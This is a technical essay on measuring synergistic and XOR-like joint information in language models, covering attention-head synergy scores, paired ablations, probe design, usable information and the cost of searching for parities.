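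Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the synergy measure. They gave the model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern, ABBA, in different words. A linear classifier trained to recognise the patterns in one vocabulary worked best on the other vocabulary when it used the middle layers. If the words are drawn at random, no single word carries information about the pattern, which depends on which words match. Information that the words carry jointly is therefore easy to read from the middle layers. This is closer to the usual meaning of integration than the head scores are, although the sources here are the input words, not the heads.

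### What the head scores measure

The target of the scores is the heads' own activity at the next token, not the answer to the prompt. A pair of heads could therefore score highly by sustaining a joint pattern of activity unrelated to the task, and a pair whose outputs together determine the answer could score zero.

Using only a vector's length also discards its direction. Suppose one head outputs a vector v if a statement in the prompt is true and −v if it is false, and another head does the same for a second statement. Together, the two outputs determine whether exactly one of the statements is true. But their lengths never change, so the measure would detect no information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification.

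Like any analysis of pairs, the measure also misses parities among three or more heads.

Because of how redundancy is defined, the score also counts unrelated heads as synergistic if each has its own memory. This is true of both definitions attributed to the study. Riedl and Rosas report that it used minimum mutual information (MMI), but its methods section gives Williams and Beer's minimum specific information, even though Rosas is an author of both papers. The table gives the values in bits.

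| Two heads | Total information | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their XOR persists | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching bits that persist | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated bits that each persist | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, each head predicts only its own next value, so all the information should be unique. But both definitions count half of a two-bit copy as synergy. This error occurs twice here, once for the current values and once for the next ones, which gives 2 bits of persistent synergy. Some of the other 14 parts become negative, so the total is still 2 bits.

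Under MMI, the persistent synergy of two unrelated heads is always twice the information that the less predictable head carries about its own next value. Heads in the middle layers could therefore rank as synergistic just because their activity changes slowly and differs from that of other heads. The difference between layers would still be real, but it would reflect specialisation rather than integration.

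An analyst can check whether measured synergy reflects integration between two heads by pairing one head's series from one response with the other head's series from a different response. This preserves each head's memory but breaks any link between the two within a response, so any synergy that remains is not evidence of integration. Riedl and Rosas recommend a similar comparison with shuffled blocks of time for any analysis of this kind. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such comparison.

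### Damaging and training the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also intervened on the models. They switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the result with switching heads off in random order. To measure the change in behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities p for the next token and the damaged model's probabilities q:

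D = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. They averaged D over the response. Both models received the text that the original model had written, so an early difference could not lead the damaged model into a different text and inflate the later values. In all four models they tested, removing heads (or experts, in DeepSeek's case) in order of synergy changed behaviour more than removing them at random.

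They then added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic quarter and least when it affected the most redundant one. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT.

These results show that the score identifies heads that matter, but not why they matter. Removing a head that supplies an essential fact on its own would also do great damage. And since most synergistic heads are in the middle layers, the comparison may only show that these layers matter more. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would separate the effect of the score from that of the layer.

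Other researchers have found that they can remove middle layers with little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that require little integration. Riedl and Rosas predict from this that the middle layers should become indispensable as the answer depends more on combining separate facts. This is testable, but a drop in performance on one maths benchmark is not enough to confirm it.

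The last experiment tested whether synergistic heads are also the best ones to train. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the synergistic half led to the highest accuracy on MATH. The advantage was about 1.4 over random heads and about 5.0 over redundant heads in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, corrected for small samples. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, they found no significant difference between the three.

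A g of 5.0 means the two groups of runs hardly overlap, but the gain in accuracy may still be small. If repeated runs differ by only half a percentage point, a gain of 2.5 points is enough to produce a g of this size. The reinforcement learning results also include each run's best result from several stages of training, judged on the same benchmark, which could favour whichever version fluctuates most.

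They explain the contrast between the two kinds of training by citing evidence that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which could use any part of the network, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. Riedl and Rosas go further and suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning to "unlock" them. One small model is weak evidence for that, especially as the two kinds of training also used different data. With only five runs each, a modest difference under supervised fine-tuning could also have gone undetected.

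### When to call a capability emergent

Riedl and Rosas use the study as one of three examples in a broader argument about emergence. The other two are groups of AI agents and people working with AI. Researchers often call a capability emergent when a system can do something its parts cannot, but they rarely say what evidence would prove them wrong. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. Researchers had earlier called abilities emergent if they appeared suddenly in larger models, but critics showed that the jump can be an artefact of how performance is scored. Riedl and Rosas consider their condition an improvement because it doesn't depend on a scoring rule.

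They expect the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They accept that researchers will often have to use such measures, but argue that PID is still needed to explain what they capture. This seems right, because although the interaction information of two heads about an answer is much easier to estimate than a full decomposition, an analyst who doesn't know that redundancy can cancel synergy will misread a value of zero as an absence of synergy.

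The synergistic-core study does not satisfy the proposed condition, because the lengths of two output vectors at the next step are not a task-relevant outcome. An analyst could satisfy it by taking the full output vectors of two heads just before the model answers and measuring their synergy about the answer. Riedl and Rosas note that the study covers only pairs, but they still describe the synergistic core as causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. They are more cautious in their own guidelines, where they warn that synergy in recorded activity does not imply synergy under intervention, and that joint behaviour among many parts does not imply a mechanism that combines many parts.

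In their guidelines, Riedl and Rosas also ask researchers to report results for a second redundancy measure of a different type and to test their method on cases with known answers. In one of these cases, two sources each carry unique information. Riedl and Rosas include it because MMI and the Bertschinger measure disagree on it. The pair of unrelated heads in the table above is an example.

### Two other ways of scoring heads

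Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treated heads as players in a cooperative game. For each head, he recorded which tokens received the most attention in 500 maths problems. He calculated how much each group of heads adds beyond its smaller subgroups, which is called the Harsanyi dividend. He defined the value of a group through its entropy, so the dividend of a pair is the mutual information between the two heads. For three heads, it is the interaction information, and a negative value indicates redundancy. It was negative for every triple he tested in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama.

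However, the sample is too small to support this conclusion. Nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT has a mutual information of about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the largest entropy measurable from 500 examples. A head has this entropy if its attention record is different for every problem. Any two such heads will seem to share 6.215 units of information, and any three will have a dividend of −6.215, even if they are unrelated. This maximum would also explain the −5.403 he reports for three GPT-2 heads, if one of them has an entropy of 5.403 and the other two have the maximum entropy.

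The dividends also have no target, so even with unlimited data they would describe only how the heads depend on one another. Bouchaffra did test a practical use, scoring each head by its own entropy plus half its mutual information with each of the other heads in its layer, then removing the lowest-scoring 20% from GPT-2. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 when he removed heads at random. The score is a strange way to choose which heads to remove, because having an exact copy raises a head's score even though it makes the head redundant. The method may have worked simply because heads whose attention hardly varies are less useful.

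Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, studied models that take both images and text. They ran each head with the image masked by noise, with the text masked, and with both masked, and measured how far the direction of its output moved from normal. If d_image, d_text and d_both are these three distances, their scores are:

- image contribution: d_both − d_text
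- text contribution: d_both − d_image
- synergy score: d_image + d_text − d_both

If masking either input changes the output by 0.5 and masking both changes it by the same amount, each input's contribution is zero and the synergy score is +0.5. If the output changes by 0.5 only when both inputs are masked, each contribution is 0.5 and the synergy score is −0.5. Qin and colleagues explain that the score is roughly synergy minus redundancy, not true synergy.

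They classify heads mainly by the ratio of the image and text contributions. Their "synergy heads" are the ones that neither input dominates, not the ones with the highest synergy scores. The head with a score of −0.5 has equal contributions, so it would normally count as a synergy head, even though either input alone is enough for it. For the head with a score of +0.5, the ratio is undefined because both contributions are zero.

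The heads Qin and colleagues identify seem to affect hallucination, in which the model describes things that are not in the image. In a sample of 50 captions, the ratio of image to text information in these heads was 0.43 to 0.54 for correct tokens and 0.28 to 0.62 for hallucinated ones. When they increased the influence of the image on these heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's score on a test for invented objects improved from 51.0 to 36.9 (lower is better). Reducing the influence of the image could make correct answers wrong. These results are evidence that the balance between image and text matters, but not that the heads compute something that requires both.

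### Testing whether a network uses joint information

A network can contain information without using it. For example, two attention heads may each carry one input to an XOR that equals the correct answer, while the model gets the answer from other heads. The first two heads have 1 bit of synergy about the answer, but removing them does not change the model's output. To find out whether the network uses two components together, an analyst has to remove each one separately and then both.

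Let v be the network's accuracy with the named components of the pair intact and the rest of the network unchanged. If the second component is missing, restoring the first changes accuracy by

v(first) − v(neither).

If the second component is present, restoring the first changes accuracy by

v(both) − v(second).

The interaction is the amount by which the presence of the second component increases the benefit of the first:

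v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither).

If v is mutual information about a target instead of accuracy, this quantity is the interaction information. Bouchaffra's formula for the dividend of a pair has the same form, where v is the value of a group of heads. Qin and colleagues' synergy score also has this form, where v is the similarity to the normal output.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely answers, and the analyst removes a component by setting its output to zero. In an XOR pair, each component supplies one input bit, and the rest of the network computes the XOR of the two bits. In a backup pair, both components output 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the network answers yes if the sum of the two outputs is above 0.5.

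| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR pair | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Backup pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Network uses only the first | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Network uses neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing one component at a time would be misleading here, because both members of the backup pair would seem useless and a member of the XOR pair would look the same as a component that performs the task alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, so their results cannot distinguish these cases either. They could test their interpretation by checking whether pairs with high synergy scores have more positive interactions than other pairs from the same layers.

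A positive interaction does not prove that the components carry synergistic information. If we raise the threshold of the backup pair from 0.5 to 1.5, the network outputs yes only when both components output 1. Removing either component then reduces accuracy to 0.5, so the interaction becomes +0.5, the same as for XOR. Each component still carries the whole answer, so the information is entirely redundant, even though the network uses it in a way that requires both components.

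The interaction also depends on the method of removal. Instead of setting a component's output to zero, an analyst can replace it with the component's output on a randomly chosen input. For the backup pair, with either threshold, accuracy is then 0.75 with one component replaced and 0.5 with both replaced independently, so the interaction is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0. For the XOR pair, the interaction is still +0.5.

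Paired removal can also detect parities of more than two components, which pairwise information measures miss. If the network computes the parity of three components, removing any one of them reduces accuracy to 0.5, and so does removing any two. Each pair therefore has an interaction of +0.5, because the third component stays in place. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since a model with 700 heads has 244,650 pairs and the analyst must test each one on many inputs. A synergy score could help the analyst choose which pairs to test first.

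A more specific test for XOR uses chosen replacement outputs instead of random ones. The analyst replaces the first component's output with the one it produces on an input where its bit has the opposite value. In an XOR pair, this reverses the network's answer, and doing the same to the second component as well restores the original answer. In a backup pair, replacing both components' outputs with those from an input that has the opposite answer always reverses the network's answer.

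## What a probe can recover, and how to probe parts together

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's frozen activations to predict a chosen target. Its score depends on both the representation and the functions the probe can compute. For joint information, the form of the probe can determine the whole result. For example, on the same four XOR points, one standard probe does no better than guessing, while another classifies every point correctly.

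### Probes on the four XOR points

The standard linear probe is logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum z = w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that Y = 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct answer. A probe that always outputs 50% has a cross-entropy of 1 bit.

Some lines classify three of the four XOR points correctly, but logistic regression doesn't converge to any of them. For example, the logit z = 2a + 2b − 1 is wrong only on (1,1). It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73 at the other three points but only 0.05 at (1,1), so its cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from predicting 50% everywhere.

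A constant 50% is in fact the best that logistic regression can do. Any weighted sum satisfies

z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(0,1) + z(1,0).

Let the margin of a point be z if Y = 1 and −z if Y = 0, so that a positive margin means a correct classification. The equation implies that the four margins add up to zero. The loss on a point is log₂(1 + e^(−margin)). This function is convex, so a negative margin raises the loss more than a positive margin of the same size lowers it. The average loss is therefore lowest when all four margins are zero, which means a predicted probability of 50% for every point.

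In a real sample the four points are rarely perfectly balanced, and the fitted line depends on the imbalance. If the imbalance is slight, logistic regression correctly classifies only the points that each make up more than a quarter of the sample. One, two or three points can do so, so accuracy on new, balanced data is 25%, 50% or 75%. The cross-entropy stays close to 1 bit, which makes it a safer score to report than accuracy.

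Adding the product ab as a third input solves the problem. The sum z = k(a + b − 2ab − ½) has a margin of k/2 at every point, so the cross-entropy approaches zero as k grows. A hidden layer of two ReLU neurons also works, because ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) equals the XOR on all four rows.

The non-linearity has to act on both inputs together. If a probe applies one network to a and another to b, then adds their outputs, the sum f(a) + g(b) still satisfies the equation above. This *additive probe* therefore can't do better than 50% either, whatever the size of the networks. Similarly, a probe with all the products of pairs still outputs 50% for every row of a three-bit parity, because its eight margins again add up to zero. To recover the parity of k bits, a probe needs a term that combines all k.

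*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) proposes monitoring a language model's activations for harmful requests with polynomial classifiers, which include explicit higher-order terms and are more flexible than linear probes.

### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how hard a target is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that takes this into account. The analyst first chooses a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The uncertainty that remains for an observer limited to this family is

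H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V,

where f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct answer y after receiving x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

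The table gives the usable information, in bits, that different families can extract from the input bits about their parity.

| Family | Two-bit XOR | Three-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0 |
| A linear threshold with one fitted probability on each side | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Logistic regression with products of pairs | 1 | 0 |
| Any function | 1 | 1 |

The second family can use a line that classifies three of the four XOR points correctly. With the threshold a + b > ½, it gives a 0% probability that the XOR is 1 on the side that holds only (0,0), and 67% on the other side. Logistic regression can't do this because its confidence has to grow with distance from the line, and the misclassified point, (1,1), is the farthest away. The term "linear probe" is therefore too vague when the score is in bits.

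Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but a reader can use only the plain text. Similarly, for XOR, adding the product ab to the representation leaves the mutual information at 1 bit but raises the information logistic regression can use from 0 to 1 bit.

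Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N samples is within

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true value. B limits how extreme the log-probabilities can be, and R measures how well the family can fit random noise in N samples. R is usually small for simple families and large for flexible ones. An analyst who wants to detect XOR has to accept a more flexible family, and so needs more data for the same precision.

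### The dispute over probe capacity

If a representation preserves its input, a flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. High accuracy might then reflect the probe's learning more than the network's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun", to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

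They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one, which suggests that its extra capacity was used mostly for memorising. Hewitt and Liang also found that a very small hidden layer made probes more selective, but that dropout, a popular way of restraining probes, did not do so reliably.

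Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a target Y. As with the loss-based estimates of Covert and colleagues, an imperfect probe underestimates this quantity:

I(R;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe.

A better probe brings this lower bound closer to the true value, so the analyst should always use the strongest one available. On this view, there is no difference between a representation encoding a task and a probe learning the task from it.

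Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives each word a single random tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorising, since it is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The representations could contribute to that score because they contain the word, and the random tag depends only on the word.

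Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe, but they also point out that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network if different sentences always produced different activations. The activations would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences, so the probe would measure a property of the language. They conclude that future work should study how easy information is to extract, which is close to what Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure.

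### When the probe computes the XOR itself

The dispute is sharper for XOR. Suppose a layer carries a and b in separate neurons because the network uses each for a different purpose and never combines them. A probe that multiplies the two recovers a XOR b perfectly. The layer contains that bit, so the estimate of mutual information is correct, but we learn nothing new from it once we know that the layer contains a and b. A layer with 100 such features would contain 4,950 pairwise XORs, and the network may have computed none of them.

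Control tasks don't detect this problem. Suppose 1,000 words fall into four equal groups by their values of a and b. A probe that reads only a, b and ab gives the same answer for all 250 words in a group, and it scores 100% on the XOR. In the control task, each word has a random binary label instead. The probe can then only choose the more common label in each group, which gives an accuracy of about 52.5%. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is about 47.5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Here it shows only that the probe hasn't memorised the words.

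Penalising complicated probes doesn't help much either. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to communicate the labels with the help of a probe, including the bits for the probe itself. But XOR is a short rule, so its penalty is small. Identifying one pair among 4,096 binary activations takes 23 bits, while sending 1,000 balanced labels directly takes 1,000 bits.

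Research on the board game Othello provides a real example. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue game transcripts with legal moves, then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes succeeded and linear ones did poorly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the error rates as more than 20% for linear probes and as low as 1.7% to 4.6% for non-linear ones in the deeper layers. These results suggested that the model stores the board in a non-linear form.

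*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) kept the linear probe but used it to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than the disc's colour. That player is black on odd moves and white on even moves, so colour is the XOR of ownership and whether the move number is odd. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared linear probes for both targets. Accuracy for colour was about 75% in every layer, while accuracy for ownership rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

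Even the 75% probably reflects little knowledge of colour. Slightly less than half of the squares are empty on average over a full game, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would score about 73%. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own, so the model doesn't need absolute colour. The successful non-linear probes most likely computed colour from ownership and the move number.

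A network can also do the multiplication itself, and then a linear probe is enough. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) approximates hidden states as sums of products, each combining a word's vector with a vector for its role in the sentence, and shows that a linear probe can read from such a state which word has which role. If both factors are bits coded as ±1, their product is their XOR, up to sign. But a probe with a strong penalty on large weights may miss such an XOR, since in the toy model of *Compressed Computation* (2025), the XOR of two features needed much larger readout weights than a single feature.

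A sensible choice is to give the probe the same form as the component that receives the representation, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. If this component is the final linear layer, it can use only linearly readable information. If it is a block with a hidden layer, the network could compute the XOR from a and b there, so a probe with a hidden layer of the same size is appropriate.

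They tested the idea with a probe built like an attention head, which extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical structure of English sentences from BERT, and far less from an untrained model. Yet none of BERT's actual heads had attention weights that closely resembled that structure. The result shows what a head could extract, but an analyst still has to remove or replace components to find out what the network uses.

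### Conditional probing

The usual way to measure what one part of a representation adds to another is to probe each separately and subtract the scores. This gives misleading results when the parts carry different information. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on the words alone would score higher than a probe on this layer. The difference would be negative even though the layer carries information the words don't.

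Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give both probes access to the baseline B. One probe receives the baseline together with the representation R, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the representation:

score = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

If performance is the negative cross-entropy, this estimates the conditional usable information,

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

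They applied the method to RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its word embeddings. They used the embeddings, which are vectors that represent each word before any context is added, as the baseline. The table shows the results for part of speech, in bits.

| Layer | Simple subtraction | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

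Simple subtraction suggests that the later layers lose a fifth of this information. Conditional probing shows that they keep nearly all the information that the embeddings lack, and lose mainly information that the embeddings already provide. For names and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings did not change the pattern.

In XOR, suppose B is the input a and R is the input b. Simple subtraction gives 0 with any probe family, because neither input is informative alone. Conditional probing can give the correct answer of 1 bit, but only if the probe can represent an interaction between the two parts. With logistic regression, both probes output 50% and the score is 0. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes of this type in all their experiments. These probes add up the contributions of the two parts, so their scores could miss information that depends on a particular combination of a word's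 embedding and its later representation.

Besides linear probes, their theory allows a probe with one hidden layer, provided that training can adjust the first layer's weights, so that the probe can ignore a part by setting the weights on that part to zero. However, a positive score from such a probe doesn't demonstrate an XOR, because the score would also be 1 bit if b alone determined Y.

### A protocol for probing parts together

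To isolate XOR-like dependence, an analyst can compare an additive probe with a joint one on the same two parts. The additive probe applies a flexible network to each part and adds the outputs, while the joint probe applies a single flexible network to both. The difference between their cross-entropies is the *interaction gain*:

gain = H_add(Y|A,B) − H_joint(Y|A,B).

The table compares the gain with two measures from earlier sections, assuming the joint probe can compute any function. All values are in bits.

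| Case | Interaction information | MMI synergy | Interaction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gain detects XOR even when redundancy masks it in interaction information, and two sources that carry separate facts don't produce a false positive. It measures how much of the answer requires a readout that combines the parts in some way other than addition, which is not the same as synergy. AND has some synergy under most definitions, but its gain is zero because adding the two inputs and applying a threshold is enough to compute it.

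Consider a synthetic layer with five neurons. Two of them carry the same fair bit a, and the other three carry independent fair bits b, c and d. The activations also vary slightly for unrelated reasons, but not enough to obscure the bits. The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose the parts, the target and the probe families in advance, and set aside test data that no probe is trained on. Score each probe by the entropy of the target minus the cross-entropy on the test data.
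2. Probe each part alone.
3. Probe all the parts with an additive probe.
4. Probe each pair with an additive probe and a joint probe, and calculate the gain.
5. Probe the whole layer with a joint probe.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with shuffled labels, and again on an untrained network.

The table gives the scores that ideal probes would reach, in bits.

| Target | Best part alone | All parts, additive | Best pair, joint | Largest gain of a pair | Whole layer, joint |
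|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied: a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive: majority of b, c and d | 0.189 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR of b and c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of b, c and d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absent: an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns show separately whether information is spread across neurons and whether a simple sum recovers it. The majority is spread over three neurons, as the gap between the best part and the whole layer shows, but a simple sum recovers it. The XOR is also spread out, and no sum recovers it. Two neurons score 1 bit each for a, which shows that a is copied. Only the probe on the whole layer detects the three-bit parity, so an analyst who skipped that probe would conclude that the information was absent.

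Counting how often patterns occur tends to overestimate joint information, but a probe scored on test data usually underestimates it when there is too little training data. The probe's cross-entropy on new examples is then too high, which makes its information estimate too low and sometimes even negative. A joint probe has more to learn than an additive one, so its measured gain over the additive probe will tend to be too small.

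Shuffling all the labels should bring every score to about zero. If it doesn't, the procedure has an error, such as test examples that also occur in the training data. A narrower shuffle can rule out a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers it examined did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

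For the interaction gain, the right control is the earlier shuffle for synergy, which mixes each part's values separately within each target value. For a binary target, the log-odds that Y = 1 then become

log [p(Y=1)/p(Y=0)] + log [p(A|Y=1)/p(A|Y=0)] + log [p(B|Y=1)/p(B|Y=0)].

This is a sum of a constant, a term for A and a term for B, so a sufficiently flexible additive probe can match any joint probe. The true gain after this shuffle is therefore zero, and any gain still measured indicates how large an error to expect.

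Probing the untrained network shows what can be recovered without training. Random weights often preserve the input bits in a recoverable form, and a joint probe will then find the XOR of b and c even before training. If the joint probe scores about the same on both networks, its success is not evidence that the network learned to compute the XOR. A much higher additive score after training is more informative, because it means training made the answer easier to extract.

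### The cost of searching

Five neurons form ten pairs, but a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 8,386,560 pairs (4,096 × 4,095 / 2). The table shows how the number of combinations grows and how long testing them one at a time would take at one millisecond per test.

| Parts combined | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 million | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 11.4 billion | 132 days |
| 4 | 11.7 trillion | 371 years |

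Checking whether the XOR of two binary activations matches the labels takes a millisecond or less, but training two flexible probes on every pair would take far longer.

A search over this many pairs also finds patterns by chance. If the target is unrelated to the layer and there are 1,000 test examples, the XOR of a typical pair matches 50% of the labels, but the best of the 8.4 million pairs matches about 58%. The analyst has to repeat the whole search on shuffled labels to learn what the best pair scores by chance, and then check the winning pair on new data.

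The difficulty is mainly computational rather than a shortage of examples. An unrelated pair has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching 40 balanced labels, so 40 noise-free examples would almost certainly identify the correct pair. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) describes finding the k relevant bits of a parity among n bits as statistically easy but computationally hard. Various networks learned such parities, but the number of training steps grew roughly like n raised to a power proportional to k.

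The networks' loss also barely changed for most of the training and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been moving towards the solution all along. This is a problem for probes because analysts commonly stop training when the loss on validation data stops improving. Hewitt and Liang, for example, stopped after four consecutive passes through the data without improvement. A rule like this could stop a parity probe's training long before the loss falls.

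Theoretical results suggest that better training methods can't avoid most of the computation needed to find a parity. According to *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), training by stochastic gradient descent on noisy data requires on the order of d^k queries to find a parity of k bits among d, whatever the network's architecture. For 4,096 dimensions, d^k is about 17 million for a pair and 69 billion for a triple. The paper gives a method that nearly reaches this limit, but each training step needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples, which is about 4,000 for a pair and 17 million for a triple. If the activations were exact bits and the labels had no errors, an analyst could find the parity quickly by solving a system of linear equations, but even a little noise makes this method fail.

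The search is much smaller if the analyst first finds linearly readable features and then tests only combinations of those. Fifty such features form 1,225 pairs. This works only if both inputs to the XOR are among the features found.

Training can also choose the directions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, trained a projection onto a few dimensions together with a non-linear probe that reads only the projected values. For part of speech, ten or fewer dimensions were enough to come within five percentage points of the best accuracy. A probe restricted to individual neurons needed more than half of them, so a search over pairs of neurons would have missed this low-dimensional subspace.

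However, the number of dimensions doesn't show how many features the probe combines. A non-linear probe can recover the XOR of a and b from the single sum a + b, and the parity of ten bits from their sum. The projection also doesn't remove the difficulty of the search, because training still has to find the right directions.

*PolySAE* (2026) learns interactions between features without using a target. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, by adding products of features. In GPT-2 small, one such product combined "coffee" and "star" in contexts about Starbucks. The learned interactions did not simply reflect how often features occur together. They could provide a shortlist of pairs to probe, but a product that helps reconstruct the activations may carry no information about a given target.

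A failed search is hard to interpret, so it helps to include a case with a known answer. The analyst can choose two features that are linearly readable from the layer, define a new target as their XOR, and run the same search with the same amount of data. If the search misses this planted XOR, its failure on the real target is not evidence that the information is absent.

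## When a linear probe finds an XOR, and what that shows

A weighted sum of two features can't recover their XOR, so if a linear probe recovers it from a layer's activations, something in the network must already have combined the features non-linearly. But the network may have no use for the XOR. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes could read XORs from a language model that seemed not to need them.

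### The disagreement behind the experiments

The experiments grew out of a dispute about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to detect what a model represents as true without using correct answers. CCS uses two versions of each question, one with the answer "true" and the other with "false", and trains a linear probe to classify one version as correct and the other as incorrect. It first subtracts each version's average activation across questions, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting which answer is present.

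Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the method can pick up an irrelevant feature instead. They added either "banana" or "shed" to each question, and CCS sometimes learned to detect the added word. Both versions of a question contain the same added word, so a probe that detected only this word would give them the same verdict. To give opposite verdicts, it has to combine the added word with the answer:

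| Answer | Added word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| true | banana | 1 |
| false | banana | 0 |
| true | shed | 0 |
| false | shed | 1 |

The verdict is 1 if exactly one of "true" and "shed" is present, so this linear probe was reading an XOR.

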